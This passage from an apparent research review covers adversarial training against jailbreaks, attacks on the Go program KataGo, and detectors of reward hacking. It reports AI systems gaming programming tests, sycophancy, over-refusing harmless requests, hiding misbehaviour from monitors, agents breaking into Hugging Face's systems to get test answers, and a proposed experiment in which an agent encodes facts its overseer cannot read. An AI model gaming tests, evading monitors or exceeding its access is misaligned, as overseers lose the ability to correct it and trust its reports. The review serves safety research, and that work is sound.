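Liu and colleagues tested a 14-billion-parameter model on WildJailbreak, a collection of requests, many of them disguised. The original model gave harmful answers to 74.2% of the disguised harmful requests. Training against fixed attacks reduced this to 50.5%, and training with a learning attacker to 37.2%. But on the older role-playing prompts, the two kinds of training did about equally well, at 10.4% and 10.6%.

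They also found that an attacker needs a changing opponent to keep varying its tactics. The attacker used a single tactic in 86.3% of its attacks against a fixed defender, but no tactic accounted for more than 30% when both learned. This supports the idea that each correction forces the searcher to look elsewhere. Redwood's contractors were not under that pressure when they could reuse their tricks.

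In experiments by Paulus and colleagues, keeping the attacker fixed roughly doubled the attack success rate on WildJailbreak, from 8.5% to 16.6%, but barely changed it on another benchmark, HarmBench (4.7% to 5.1%). Two other design changes had larger effects on WildJailbreak. The rate rose to 30.8% when the judge scored each answer separately instead of comparing two, and to 49.5% when the training examples came from the newest version of each model instead of a running average of recent versions, which made learning more stable.

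Wen and colleagues got the opposite result on safety. Their defender gave harmful answers to 19.8% of disguised harmful requests after training with a learning attacker, but to only 12.7% after training with a fixed attacker or on plain harmful requests with no attacker. Training with an attacker did make the defender answer more of the harmless requests that were worded like attacks. It answered 49.6% of these after training with no attacker, 91.6% with a fixed attacker and 96.8% with a learning one. In this experiment, the learning attacker mainly helped the defender tell harmful requests from harmless ones, and did not make it refuse more of the harmful ones.

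### Learning together or in turn

Wen and colleagues update the two models in turns. Paulus and colleagues update both at the same time because they consider taking turns inefficient and potentially unstable. Neither study varies only the timing of updates, so the evidence about timing is indirect.

The learning algorithm and the form of the reward seem to matter more than whether the two models learn simultaneously or take turns. The success rate of PAIR fell by 84% in the study by Paulus and colleagues, who trained the models simultaneously, and by 43% in the one by Wen and colleagues, who had them take turns. But Paulus and colleagues also tried simultaneous training with a judge that scores each answer and a learning algorithm close to the one that Wen and colleagues use. The success rate on WildJailbreak was then 22.3%, much closer to the 19.8% that Wen and colleagues obtained. The comparison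 is rough because the judges in these tests differ.

The evidence on sharing a network is also mixed. Paulus et al. and Wen et al. both argue for separate models, and their defenders resist attacks better than the shared model of Liu et al. in most of their tests. But *Be Your Own Red Teamer* reports that using separate models made its Qwen defender worse, with attacks succeeding 4.9% to 7.1% of the time instead of 1.3% to 3.0%.

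Training against a learning attacker also takes more computing time. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, joint training took 44% to 48% longer than training on fixed attacks, mainly because the model had to write new attacks during training.

### The cost in usefulness

A low success rate for attacks means little unless we also know how often the model refuses harmless requests. The Llama model that Paulus and colleagues trained had the largest drop, from answering 98.8% of harmless requests worded like attacks before training to 69.9% afterwards. Their Qwen model fell only from 100% to 94.4%. The Llama model's extra caution did not extend to harmless requests that merely sound dangerous, such as how to kill a process on a Linux computer. It answered 84.4% of those before training and 88.0% afterwards.

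Other studies found smaller losses on the disguised harmless requests. The share answered fell from 98.4% to 93.6% for Liu and colleagues' Llama model, and from 100% to 94.4% for the larger of the two Qwen models that Wen and colleagues trained. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* trained only on harmful requests, so the model got no reward for answering harmless ones. Its defenders refused 24% to 25% of the safe prompts in a test of excessive refusal. The paper gives no figure for the same models before training, so we can't tell how much of this the training caused.

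Some models also became less capable generally. In *Be Your Own Red Teamer*, the Qwen model's score fell from 79.5 to 72.6 on a broad test of knowledge and from 84.8 to 78.0 on a programming test. Developers may be able to recover lost ability, but doing so can make the model less safe. When Liu and colleagues trained their 14-billion-parameter model only on the contest, its score for following ordinary instructions fell from 36.9 to 21.0. They restored it to 38.1 by also training the model to imitate answers it had given before the contest. With this addition, the model gave harmful answers to 37.2% of disguised harmful requests, up from 27.2%.

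Hubinger's second condition for acceptability is that a ban should not make a hard task much harder. A model that refuses three in ten harmless requests because of their wording does not meet this condition. Wen and colleagues' smaller Qwen model comes much closer to meeting it, but still gives harmful answers to about one in five disguised harmful requests.

### Go programs and new opponents

In the chatbot studies, the judges make mistakes and the defenders are fairly small models. Go avoids both problems, because the rules determine exactly who has won and KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, is a reinforcement learning agent with superhuman ability. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) used KataGo to test whether repeated attack and correction could remove a known weakness.

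An earlier project had found the weakness by training an adversary against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could see how KataGo's network would respond to any position, but not the network's parameters. It learned to capture groups of KataGo's stones that form a ring, because KataGo judges such groups poorly. It won 97% of games against a 2022 version of KataGo, although its play was otherwise so weak that amateurs could beat it. People can learn the trick, and can easily teach a beginner to defend against it.

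KataGo's developer responded by starting a small fraction of its training games from positions like these. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, a May 2023 network trained this way beat the original adversary in 94.1% of games, even without looking ahead. But *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports that after further training against the improved program, the adversary won 47% of games when KataGo ran 4,096 steps of search before each move, and 17.5% when it ran 100,000. KataGo needs only about 64 steps to play at a superhuman level. The project's researchers thought that much more adversarial training might still make attacks impractical to find.

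Tseng and colleagues tested later versions, which had received more than twice as much of this training. A new adversary won 56% of games against a version from May 2024, even at 65,536 steps of search. Another adversary beat a version from December 2023 in 91% of games at 512 steps by exploiting an unrelated weakness, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no benefit.

They then ran their own contest for nine rounds. In each round, the defender played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself, until it stopped improving. A new version of the adversary then trained against the frozen defender. The defenders quickly learned to win more than 95% of games against the adversary they trained against, at 256 steps of search, and they could still beat earlier ones. But the final adversary won 42% of games against the final defender at 65,536 steps. Training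 that adversary took only 26% as much computing power as training the defender.

To imitate an outside attacker, Tseng and colleagues also trained an adversary that had never played the earlier defenders. Using less than 5% of the final defender's training compute, it won 81% of games when that defender used 512 steps of search. At 4,096 steps it won only 4%, and further training did not help. By contrast, an adversary that could beat the original KataGo when it used little search soon learned to beat it when it used much more. The nine rounds therefore made the program harder to exploit, but only when it used a lot of search.

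Three of the rounds looked more successful than they were because the new adversary did relatively badly against its defender. The final adversary beat those defenders too, even at high levels of search. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the earlier adversaries had become stuck during training and that the defenders were no more robust than the last one. This is a serious problem for any procedure that stops when the overseer finds no more failures, because an overseer that has stopped learning can find none even when the agent still has some.

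Every adversary in the nine rounds attacked ring-shaped groups, which differed in their size, their position and the stones inside the ring. Human players find these variations about equally easy to handle, but KataGo learned to defend against some and not others. Tseng and colleagues also trained a Go program with a different type of neural network, and it lost 78% of games to an adversary of the same kind. They suspect self-play is the cause, because an agent that plays only copies of itself has little reason to explore positions that neither side understands.

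Correcting a known weakness took much less computing power than finding a new one, with the adversaries using 18 times as much as the defenders over the nine rounds. Tseng and colleagues therefore think that a large enough variety of attacks might eventually make a Go program fully robust, and suggest relaxed or latent adversarial training as possible ways to find attacks faster.

A strict ban may be easier to learn than a defence in Go, because KataGo has no equivalent of a refusal and must analyse a dangerous position correctly to escape it. Redwood's researchers later made a similar point about their injury filter, which could fail simply by misreading a sentence. They argued that some of the most worrying catastrophes, such as an AI system hacking into the computers it runs on, would take great skill, and that a system with this skill should find it easy to refrain if training gave it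 the right incentives. The chatbot results only partly support this argument, because attackers could still get those models to answer even though refusing was always possible.

### Longer conversations and longer tasks

The chatbot studies mostly train on one request and one reply, and their defenders do much worse in longer conversations. Liu and colleagues tested an attack planned over several turns. Its success rate fell from 88% to 80% against their 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and from 76% to 66% against the 14-billion-parameter one. Wen and colleagues extended their own method to several turns by changing the attacker's instructions. The same kind of attack succeeded on 85.4% of harmful requests, down from 94.9%. In these figures, the attacker succeeds on a request if any of ten strategies works, so they are closer to a worst case than the single-prompt results.

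None of the four studies trains an agent that uses tools or works on a task for hours, where a violation might be one action among thousands. A Go game involves a long series of decisions, but the defender faces a single opponent under fixed rules, and every game ends with a clear result. An agent that manages files or sends emails can fail in many more ways, and its judge may have to recognise a violation that builds up over many harmless-looking steps.

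Even a perfect score on one of these benchmarks would be far from enough to show worst-case reliability. The Llama model that Wen and colleagues trained gave no harmful answers to the plainly worded requests in HarmBench. But such requests are easier to refuse than disguised ones, and a few hundred harmless answers cannot rule out a failure rate of nearly 1%.

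## What happens when a detector's verdict becomes part of the agent's reward?

Putting a detector's verdict into the reward usually makes forbidden behaviour rarer, but the detector often becomes less accurate as the agent trains against it. Detectors seem to stay accurate longer if they have first been trained against a model that cheats on purpose. Even so, language models trained against detectors have often kept cheating or become worse at their task.

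### Blocking and penalties in Atari games

In 2017, William Saunders and colleagues had a person watch a reinforcement learning agent play Atari games and block its dangerous moves. In their study, *Trial without Error*, each of three games had one forbidden outcome. The agent had to keep its paddle away from the bottom of the screen in Pong, avoid shooting its own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and avoid losing a life on the first level of Road Runner.

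One of the researchers watched the agent play each game at reduced speed for about four hours. Whenever the agent chose a move that would lead to the forbidden outcome, the person substituted a safe move and gave the agent a penalty in place of its reward. The researchers then trained a neural network, called the Blocker, to imitate these decisions, and it took over for another 12 to 24 hours of play at normal speed. The researchers set it to block doubtful moves too, because a needless block does the agent little harm, whereas a single missed catastrophe counts as a failure.

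Agents with no oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. Agents with oversight caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. The Pong Blocker also stopped every attempt to enter the forbidden zone by an agent that the researchers had earlier rewarded for doing so. In both games the forbidden outcome was easy to recognise, and an ordinary agent had little to gain from it.

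Road Runner was harder because there are many ways to lose a life, and dying at the right moment sends the agent back to collect more points on the first level. An early version of the Blocker kept deaths rare until the agent had played 16 million frames (single images of the game). By then the agent had found a kind of death that the Blocker did not recognise. Training reinforced this behaviour, and the death rate rose almost to the level of an agent with no oversight. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistaken labels among the Blocker's 20,000 training frames and retrained it. The death rate fell from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001, which is one fiftieth of the rate without oversight.

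They also tested the penalty without the block. After the person had finished overseeing, the agent could make any move but lost points for catastrophic ones. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than anything the agent could earn in an episode, so it could never gain by causing a catastrophe. Catastrophes became much rarer than with no oversight but never stopped entirely.

In Pong, the cause was forgetting. Once the agent avoids the forbidden zone, it no longer gets penalties there, and further learning about the rest of the game can make it forget to stay away. The researchers checked this by counting how often a trained agent attempted a catastrophe while the Blocker was still in place. It made 0.012 attempts per episode while it was learning, 0.003 with learning switched off, and none when learning was off and it always took its most probable move. Even after the agent had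 mastered the game, its probability of choosing a catastrophic move drifted between one in a billion and three in ten.

A more accurate detector would not solve this problem, because there was nothing to detect while the agent was forgetting. A searcher might help by recreating old failures in simulation, so that the agent keeps learning to avoid them without causing real harm.

Human time was another obstacle. The researchers estimated the time a person needs as

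time per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

The better an agent behaves, the longer it takes to gather examples for its detector. In Pong, the Blocker learned from 120 examples of catastrophic moves. One observation in 166 involved such a move, and the person took 0.8 seconds over each observation, so collecting the examples took 4.4 hours. With an agent that had already learned to avoid the zone, only about one observation in 100,000 would involve a catastrophic move, and collecting 120 examples would take 110 days. *Trial without Error* suggests, as one remedy, using agents that seek out catastrophes.

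### Training the detector against a cheating model

In February 2026, Beigi and colleagues applied a similar idea to language models. Their Hacker, the model that stands in for a badly behaved agent, produces many cheating answers, and their Auditor learns to recognise them. They studied three ways of scoring well without doing what people want: agreeing with a user who is wrong (sycophancy), padding answers, and gaming programming tests, for instance by writing the expected outputs into the code.

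The Auditor needs examples of both genuine answers and cheating. For the genuine ones, Beigi and colleagues use answers that people preferred and that also pass a check specific to the task. Cheating is harder to label, because the Hacker sometimes earns a high score with a good answer. An Auditor that learned to reject everything the Hacker wrote would end up penalising good work. They therefore pick out the Hacker's suspicious answers with a formula:

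S = (1 − C) × G

G is the amount by which the Hacker's answer outscores the answer people preferred, divided by the amount by which the preferred answer outscores one that people rejected. If the Hacker's answer scores lower than the preferred one, G is zero. C compares the change in the reward model's activations from the rejected answer to the preferred one with the change from the rejected answer to the Hacker's. It is 1 if the changes point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated.

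Suppose the rejected answer scores 1, the preferred answer 2 and the Hacker's answer 4, so G is 2. If C is 0.9, the Hacker's answer seems to be better in the way people wanted, and S is 0.2. If C is 0.1, the answer got its higher score in some other way, and S is 1.8. Answers with a high S become the Auditor's examples of cheating.

An Auditor trained like this might learn only to measure C, which would make it easy to mislead. Beigi and colleagues tested this with a set of genuine answers with a low C and cheating answers with a high C. They scored detectors on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A detector that used only the direction of the change fell from 0.64 to 0.43 on the misleading set, which is worse than chance. The Auditor's score fell only from 0.82 to 0.79, so it must have learned more than how to measure C.

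The Auditor is trained with the usual loss for yes-or-no predictions, plus a second term that rewards it for grouping genuine answers together and cheating answers together in its activations. Adding the second term raised its detection score from 0.76 to 0.82. Auditors with 5 to 10 million parameters detected cheating poorly, and detecting code gaming took about 50 million parameters, twice as many as detecting padding.

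The contest can fail if either player gets too far ahead. When the Auditor flags everything, the Hacker gets no useful signal about what to try next, and when the Auditor lags behind, new kinds of cheating get past it. Beigi and colleagues use several measures to keep the players level:

- For the first 200 steps, the Auditor updates once for every five updates of the Hacker.
- After that, the Auditor updates only while it rates the Hacker's recent answers as more likely genuine than not.
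- The Auditor also trains on a store of up to 1,000 old cheating answers that still fool it.
- The Hacker trains against a slowly changing average of recent Auditors, so it does not chase the quirks of the latest one.

These measures affect the agent that trains later. Its rate of code gaming was 18.4% with them, 25.5% without the first 200 steps, and 25.0% with a store of only 250 answers.

In the second stage, the Auditor stops learning and the real agent trains on R × A^γ, where R is the original reward and A is the Auditor's estimate of how likely an answer is to be genuine. Beigi and colleagues set γ to 2 for sycophancy and padding and to 3 for code gaming. With γ at 3, an answer that the Auditor rates at 0.9 keeps 73% of its reward, and one rated at 0.2 keeps less than 1%. Among high-scoring programming answers, genuine ones kept 80.5% of their reward on average and cheating ones 7.3%.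 On average, a cheating answer would therefore receive more reward than an honest one only if its original score were more than 11 times as high. Higher values of γ reduced cheating more but took too much reward away from genuine answers.

The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B, one of the three models. "Retrained reward model" means a reward model improved once using the Hacker's answers, with no Auditor.

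| Measure | Before reinforcement learning | Standard training | Retrained reward model | With the Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 34.1% | 67.6% | 43.1% | 36.4% |
| Code gaming | 3.8% | 56.9% | 32.3% | 18.4% |
| Answer length (tokens) | 142 | 341 | 184 | 157 |
| Helpfulness score | 44.8 | 79.2 | 70.4 | 78.6 |
| Programming tasks solved | 31.6% | 37.1% | 36.8% | 38.4% |

With the Auditor, sycophancy rose by only about two percentage points during reinforcement learning, and the model kept almost all of the helpfulness that standard training gives. Code gaming was less than a third as common as under standard training, but still nearly five times as common as before reinforcement learning, so the agent had learned to cheat despite the Auditor.

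Beigi and colleagues argue that retraining the reward model is a one-time fix that the agent can eventually get around, while the Auditor acts on every answer throughout training. But the Auditor is also frozen at that stage, so its advantage probably comes from reading the reward model's activations, which contained information about cheating that the model's score left out. Among high-scoring answers, the reward model gave genuine ones an average of 0.91 and cheating ones 0.89, while the Auditor gave them 0.89 and 0.21.

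An Auditor works better when it has trained on the kind of cheating it will meet. One trained only on sycophancy reduced code gaming from 61.3% to 48.2%, whereas one trained on code gaming reduced it to 19.6%. Cheating spread from one kind to another more easily than the Auditor's skill did. Training a Hacker only to game programming tests also raised its sycophancy from 36.2% to 58.7%, although its reward did not favour sycophancy.

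### Detectors that were accurate before training

In November 2026, Wong and colleagues reported much less success with detectors that had not been trained against an opponent. They trained the small language model Qwen3-4B in three environments, running each experiment ten times with the training data in a different order. In the programming environment, the agent could replace the function that tested its work. In a medical chat, it got half marks for agreeing with a patient's mistaken diagnosis. In the third, it wrote short biographies and could raise its score by inventing details.

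The experiments used two kinds of detector. One was a probe, a small classifier that reads the agent's activations, trained on examples from other tasks. The other was a much larger language model, Qwen3 235B, which judged the agent's answers from a general description of reward hacking. Both were set to flag about 5% of honest answers in a test before the agent's training.

Most of the programming runs still ended in cheating, whether agents were penalised for what the judge flagged or for what the probe flagged. A run counted as cheating if cheating answers outnumbered correct ones, or if correct answers had almost disappeared. Agents trained with the judge were only slightly better at programming than before, and those trained with the probe were slightly worse.

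A detector's accuracy before training was a poor guide to how well it would work. The artificial detectors with random errors matched or beat real ones that had been equally or more accurate at the start. With the 90% version, honest work earned about 1.25 points and cheating about 0.8. With the 70% version, cheating still earned more than honest work, yet that version did at least as well as the real detectors, which shows how little they achieved.

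Judges with similar accuracy before training also led to different results. Wong and colleagues compared four language models as judges, and the more capable ones generally lost less accuracy during training. After training, agents judged by GLM 5.1 solved 19.4% of the programming problems, compared with 12.7% for those judged by Qwen3 235B. Letting the judge reason before its verdict helped Qwen3 235B but made GLM 5.1 less accurate by the end of training. Developers may therefore have to run the training to find out which judge to use.

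### How strong the penalty should be

Wong and colleagues varied the penalty from 1.5 to 6 points, or from half to twice the reward for a correct program. The weakest penalties did not stop cheating at all, partly because cheating earned about 1.95 points more than an honest attempt before any penalty. A 1.5-point penalty would therefore not deter cheating even if the detector were perfect.

Heavier penalties and detectors set to flag more answers both suppressed cheating in more runs. But a stronger penalty also gives the agent more reason to adapt to the detector, and more information about it. When the detector was a probe, the agent adapted more as the penalty's share of the total reward grew. The worst results came from a 6-point penalty scaled to the detector's score, so that more suspicious answers lost more points. In 40% of those runs, the agent ended up producing only wrong answers.

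A gentler option is to leave flagged attempts out of training without penalising them. When the detector was a probe, this prevented the agent's activations from shifting towards ones the probe scores favourably, but cheating that the probe already missed could still become more common. Leaving out flagged attempts brought no benefit when the detector was a language model judge.

Easier problems reduced cheating with or without a detector. Wong and colleagues prepared three sets of problems, of which the untrained model could solve 20%, 38% and 49%. Without a detector, every run on the hardest set ended in cheating, compared with 60% of runs on the easiest, where cheating also began about 70 steps later. To check whether the easier problems had only delayed cheating, the researchers extended those runs from 400 to 800 steps and saw little change. An agent that can often succeed honestly has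 less to gain by cheating, and it gets more practice at honest work before it discovers how to cheat.

The researchers then combined these lessons in the other two environments. They flagged more answers, replaced hard problems with easier ones, and either used a more capable judge or dropped the answers that a probe flagged. In the medical chat environment, sycophancy fell to the level of an agent trained without any reward for it, with little or no loss of accuracy. In the biography environment, the improved judge stopped the cheating, but the improved probe reduced it only slightly. That probe had caught 68% of the cheating in its own training data but only about 30% of the cheating that emerged while the agent trained.

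Despite these gains, Wong and colleagues conclude that no method fully prevented reward hacking without affecting performance. They advise developers to fix flaws in their training environments as well as look for better detectors.

### Why the two studies disagree

Beigi and colleagues expect a frozen Auditor to remain reliable because ordinary training puts it under less pressure than the Hacker did. But in experiments by Wong and colleagues, ordinary training alone made fixed detectors much less accurate. The two groups disagree partly because they measured different things. Wong and colleagues could compare a detector's verdicts with the truth throughout training, because a program can check for cheating in their programming environment. Beigi and colleagues measured how often the finished agent cheated but give no figures for the Auditor's accuracy as the agent trained, so their results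 don't rule out a gradual loss of accuracy.

Their figures for code gaming also depend on another language model, GPT-4, which classified the answers. Using a separate judge is sensible, but it may share the detector's weaknesses. When Wong and colleagues trained agents against Qwen3 235B, its accuracy on the agents' answers fell by 43%. The accuracy of three other judges that the agents had not trained against fell by 30% to 34%. The true rate of code gaming with the Auditor could therefore be higher than 18.4%. But undetected cheating probably does not account for the whole improvement, because the agent also solved slightly more problems on tests it had not seen.

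The most obvious difference between the designs is what the detectors were trained on. The Hacker starts from the same model as the agent and exploits the same reward model, so the Auditor probably sees much of the cheating that the agent will later discover. Wong and colleagues trained their ordinary probe on other tasks. They also trained a probe on the cheating from three earlier runs, which is closer to how the Auditor is trained. When they repeated those runs with the new probe, none ended in cheating and the agent did not adapt to the probe. On seven runs with the data in a new order, the probe still suppressed cheating, but the agent adapted to it about as much as to an ordinary probe. Training on the right examples clearly helps, but here it prevented adaptation only in the repeated runs.

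The detectors also use different inputs. A probe reads the agent's activations, and every training step changes the network that produces them. The Auditor reads a frozen reward model, which the agent can influence only through the text of its answers. This should make the Auditor harder to mislead, but it cannot be the full explanation, because the language-model judges were also frozen and read only text, and they still lost accuracy.

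A detector's miss rate may also matter, as it did for the lie detectors that Cundy and Gleave tested. On high-scoring answers, the Auditor missed 5% to 9% of the cheating, depending on the task, while the probe for biographies missed about 70%.

The Auditor's rating changes the agent's reward continuously, so the agent learns from every small difference between two ratings. Penalties that worked this way produced the most breakdowns in the experiments by Wong and colleagues. The Auditor may have avoided the same result because its reward model scored good answers about as highly as cheating ones, so any reduction for cheating made honesty the better choice. In the programming environment that Wong and colleagues used, cheating reliably passed the tests, while honest attempts usually failed.

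On this evidence, practice against a Hacker probably helps a fixed detector withstand the kinds of cheating the Hacker tried, but there is less reason to expect it to withstand other kinds. Wang and colleagues warn that when an evaluator and a model adapt to each other, they often end up sharing blind spots instead of eliminating them, and a Hacker and an Auditor could do the same. A direct test would be fairly easy, since Wong and colleagues have published their environments. Researchers could train an Auditor for the programming tasks, freeze it, and track its accuracy against the known answers while a new agent trains.

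### Removal or concealment

Training against a detector can hide a behaviour instead of removing it. Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026) found in *Training Natural Schemers* that a model's compliance can also come to depend on whether it is being watched, although in their experiments this was mainly due to traits they had given the model before reinforcement learning.

In either case, the detector's record could look the same as it would if the agent had stopped misbehaving, so developers need to check some of its verdicts independently. In the medical chat, Wong and colleagues asked people to compare answers without seeing the judge's labels, and the people agreed with the labels in 96% of 50 cases. The judge was the model that scored the agent's answers, but developers could check a detector the same way. They would have to repeat the check during training, because a detector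 that agrees with people at the start may not agree with them later.

### What OpenAI does with its monitors

Developers can also use a detector without putting its verdict into the reward. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) describes using a language model, GPT-4o, to read transcripts from a more advanced model while it was training on programming tasks. The transcripts included the model's written reasoning, which often contained explicit plans to cheat. The monitor caught much more cheating when it had access to this reasoning than when it had only the actions.

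During this training, the model discovered two ways of cheating that worked in nearly all of its environments. Staff noticed each one and fixed the bugs that made it possible, and the cheating then fell away. The monitor's verdict did not affect the model's reward, so the model had no incentive to satisfy the monitor. But people have to understand and fix each flaw, and a fix removes one opportunity to cheat without making the model less inclined to look for others.

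In a separate experiment, OpenAI lowered the reward whenever the monitor flagged the model's reasoning. The model cheated less and solved more tasks honestly, but the monitor missed almost all of the cheating that remained. The monitor could read only the reasoning, so one that also had access to the model's actions might have caught more. OpenAI recommended that developers avoid strong training pressure on a model's reasoning, since reading it may be one of the few ways to oversee models more capable than people.

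OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also describes monitors that read the full transcripts whenever Astra uses tools inside the company, and that page staff who can stop the work. Each model must pass an alignment evaluation before employees can use it. Some of these controls followed an incident in which agents running on an internal model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get the answers to a cybersecurity test. OpenAI then paused some training for two weeks while it expanded monitoring and isolated its training systems more strictly. It held back certain larger reinforcement learning runs for longer.

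OpenAI may still include some judgements about misconduct in the reward. Its *Safety overview* (2026) attributes Astra's better behaviour partly to changes in how the company grades attempts during reinforcement learning, but does not specify what the graders look for. A grader that marks an attempt down for breaking a rule is a detector whose verdict is part of the reward.

OpenAI openly trains Astra against an automated attacker to resist prompt injections, as it did with the Atlas browser agent. In tests with instructions hidden in outside material, the model's defence success rate rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. A judge can often tell from the agent's actions whether it followed a planted instruction, so the agent has less to gain from misleading the judge. Judging a model's intentions from its written reasoning is much less certain, and a penalty based on that reasoning could leave developers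 without the evidence they rely on.

That evidence may be getting weaker anyway. OpenAI reports that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade the company's monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI has found no sign of hidden messages in the reasoning, and Astra broke fewer safety and security restrictions than its predecessor. However, the company now wants auditing methods that do not depend on a model's written reasoning.

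## How can the overseer stay ahead of the agent?

An overseer must be able to find out what the agent knows about the act it is judging, but it does not have to be more capable than the agent at everything. Researchers have proposed giving the overseer more computing power, extra training or access to the agent's knowledge. These proposals rest on assumptions that nobody has tested with highly capable agents. Estimates from simple games suggest that an overseer much weaker than the agent would usually fail.

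### Knowing what the agent knows

Suppose developers train an agent to write original essays using a library of 10,000 books, and forbid plagiarism. The overseer reads each essay but has time to check only ten of the books. If the agent copies a chapter from an obscure book, the overseer will probably mistake the essay for original work and reward it. The agent has information about the chapter's source that the overseer lacks, so training can make copying more common.

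An overseer can reliably penalise an act only if it can learn what the agent knows about that act. Christiano calls this the informed oversight problem and uses plagiarism as an example. Seeing everything the agent sees may not be enough. An overseer watching an agent defend a computer network could record all the traffic and still not recognise the few bits that let an attacker in. But the overseer does not need to understand everything about how the agent works. To judge whether an essay is plagiarised, it needs to know only the source of the chapter.

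Arbital's encyclopedia entry *Informed oversight* gives a mathematical example of a violation that is hard to detect. The agent must output a binary string that does not equal O(111x) for any short string x, where O is a function that scrambles its input. The agent can easily break this rule by choosing an x and computing O(111x). The overseer sees only the result, which looks random, and may have to try every possible x to find the violation. If x has 60 binary digits, a computer that tried a billion possibilities per second would need about 37 years. The overseer could find x immediately if it could read the agent's working, but it would first have to know how the agent represents its thoughts.

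A cautious overseer could reject anything it does not understand, but this would permanently rule out many useful proposals. Christiano considered this approach in 2018, using the example of an AI system that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and defends it with physics that nobody can follow. The overseer could instead ask for an explanation, but rewarding the agent for a convincing one may teach it to be persuasive rather than honest.

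### Rare checks with heavy penalties

Saunders, in *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, suggests making up for rare detection with a larger penalty, an idea that goes back to the philosopher Jeremy Bentham. If the overseer checks ten random books out of 10,000, it has a 0.1% chance of finding the one that the agent copied. Suppose an essay that passes earns 1 point and one that the overseer catches loses K points. Copying then earns an average of

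0.999 × 1 − 0.001 × K

which is negative once K is above 999. The agent does better by writing an honest essay, even though the overseer would miss 999 copied essays in every 1,000.

This works only if the agent takes the rare penalty into account. An agent that learns by trial and error would copy about 1,000 essays, on average, before its first penalty, and training would reinforce copying until then. False alarms are also a problem, because if the overseer wrongly flagged one original essay in 1,000, penalties would reduce the average reward for original essays as much as for copied ones.

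Another side effect Saunders points out is that an agent that cannot read the whole library may become too cautious about copying something by accident. Since many books discuss Shakespeare, it might write about an obscure blog post instead, even if an essay on Shakespeare would be more useful. Saunders would reduce this caution by basing the penalty on an estimate of the chance of detection. An estimate that is too low would still deter known violations, because it makes the penalty larger.

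### A test for hidden information

Saunders's *Proposal for an Implementable Toy Model of Informed Oversight* describes a small experiment to test whether an agent would learn to hide what it knows. The agent receives data and has to remove one sensitive fact while changing as little else as possible. For example, it might edit medical records so that nobody can tell which patients smoke.

The overseer gets a batch of edited records, learns the smoking status of half the patients, and tries to predict the status of the others. The agent's reward is higher when these predictions are worse. The agent also gets a reward for hiding the information in a form that its own decoding network can read. It therefore has a reason to invent a code that the overseer cannot read, perhaps in the last digits of each patient's blood pressure.

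Saunders expects the agent to find such a code, depending on how the rewards are weighted. The overseer could then measure the deception by running the agent's decoder and seeing how much information remained. In one variation, the agent chooses how much random noise to add to the copy of the decoder that it gives the overseer, and so, in effect, how honest to be. The proposal reports no results. Real agents would be harder to check because they don't usually have a separate network that decodes what they are hiding.

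### Overseers built from copies of a model

Christiano's main answer is to combine people with several copies of the agent, so that together they are more capable than the agent alone. This is part of a plan called iterated amplification. At first, a person is more capable than the agent and can judge its work unaided. As the agent improves, the person uses several copies of it as assistants, and this team judges the agent as it continues to learn. Eventually the copies do almost all the work.

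A large enough team can solve the plagiarism problem. A thousand copies reading ten different books each could cover the whole library in the time one overseer needs for ten books. The scrambled string is harder because, although a thousand computers would cut the search from 37 years to about two weeks, the agent could bring it back to about 37 years by adding ten digits to x. Extra copies help most when the overseer can divide the problem into manageable parts.

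In *Prize for probable problems* (2018), Christiano offered $10,000 for the best evidence that the plan was doomed and listed several ways it could fail. Some kinds of thinking may be both too complex to learn safely from a person and impossible to divide safely. Errors may grow as each team trains the next model. Informed oversight may be impossible even if amplification works well in other respects, and Christiano thought this most likely when the overseer has to determine which behaviour is catastrophic. This is a serious weakness for adversarial oversight, which depends on that judgement.

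One of the winning objections concerns malicious inputs. Christiano hoped to protect the team by giving each copy a piece of the problem too small to manipulate that copy. But the team as a whole may be able to carry out any computation, in which case an attacker could hide a program in the input and get the team to run it, with each copy performing only a harmless-looking step. Limiting what each copy sees could even make the attack harder to notice.

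Evidence from Go suggests that extra computation can correct some of a model's blind spots while leaving others largely in place. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, compares amplification with the search that KataGo performs before each move, which runs the same network many times. One early adversary won 99% of games against KataGo without search but lost once KataGo examined as few as 32 positions. The adversary that attacked ring-shaped groups still won 76% of games when KataGo examined 10 million. A team of copies could likewise share a blind spot, or a hidden aim, as in Hubinger's recursion problem.

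### Oversight leagues

In 2022, Paul Bricman proposed oversight leagues, in which an agent and an evaluator train against each other. The evaluator is a model that scores the agent's behaviour, and it gets additional help. Bricman took the idea of a league from AlphaStar, a program that learned the video game StarCraft II by playing against many versions of itself.

Bricman's argument rests on five assumptions:

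1. Nobody will be able to write down human values exactly before AI transforms society, so developers will have to rely on an imperfect evaluator.
2. Agents and evaluators can be ranked on a single scale of capability, and an agent far enough up the scale can game any fixed evaluator.
3. People cannot improve fast enough to remain reliable evaluators.
4. An evaluator can be slightly ahead of the agent without making the contest too hard for the agent to learn from.
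5. If the agent gets even slightly ahead, it can avoid detection and make its lead permanent.

It follows that the evaluator must improve at least as fast as the agent, without depending on people for each improvement. Bricman proposes five sources of training:

| Source of training | What the player learns from | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Present opponents | The newest version of the other player | Both |
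| Past opponents | A mixture of earlier versions | Both |
| Future opponents | Simulated later versions of the agent | Evaluator |
| Small alterations | Examples changed slightly to cause the largest error | Mainly the evaluator |
| Contrastive dreaming | Examples changed heavily to get the best score, then labelled as bad | Mainly the evaluator |

Training against past opponents keeps each player from forgetting what it learned earlier. The evaluator can also train against future versions of the agent, which helps it avoid changes that the agent could easily counter. Developers simulate several further rounds of learning by both players and use the results to adjust the present evaluator. The simulated agents could be dangerous, so Bricman would run them in isolation.

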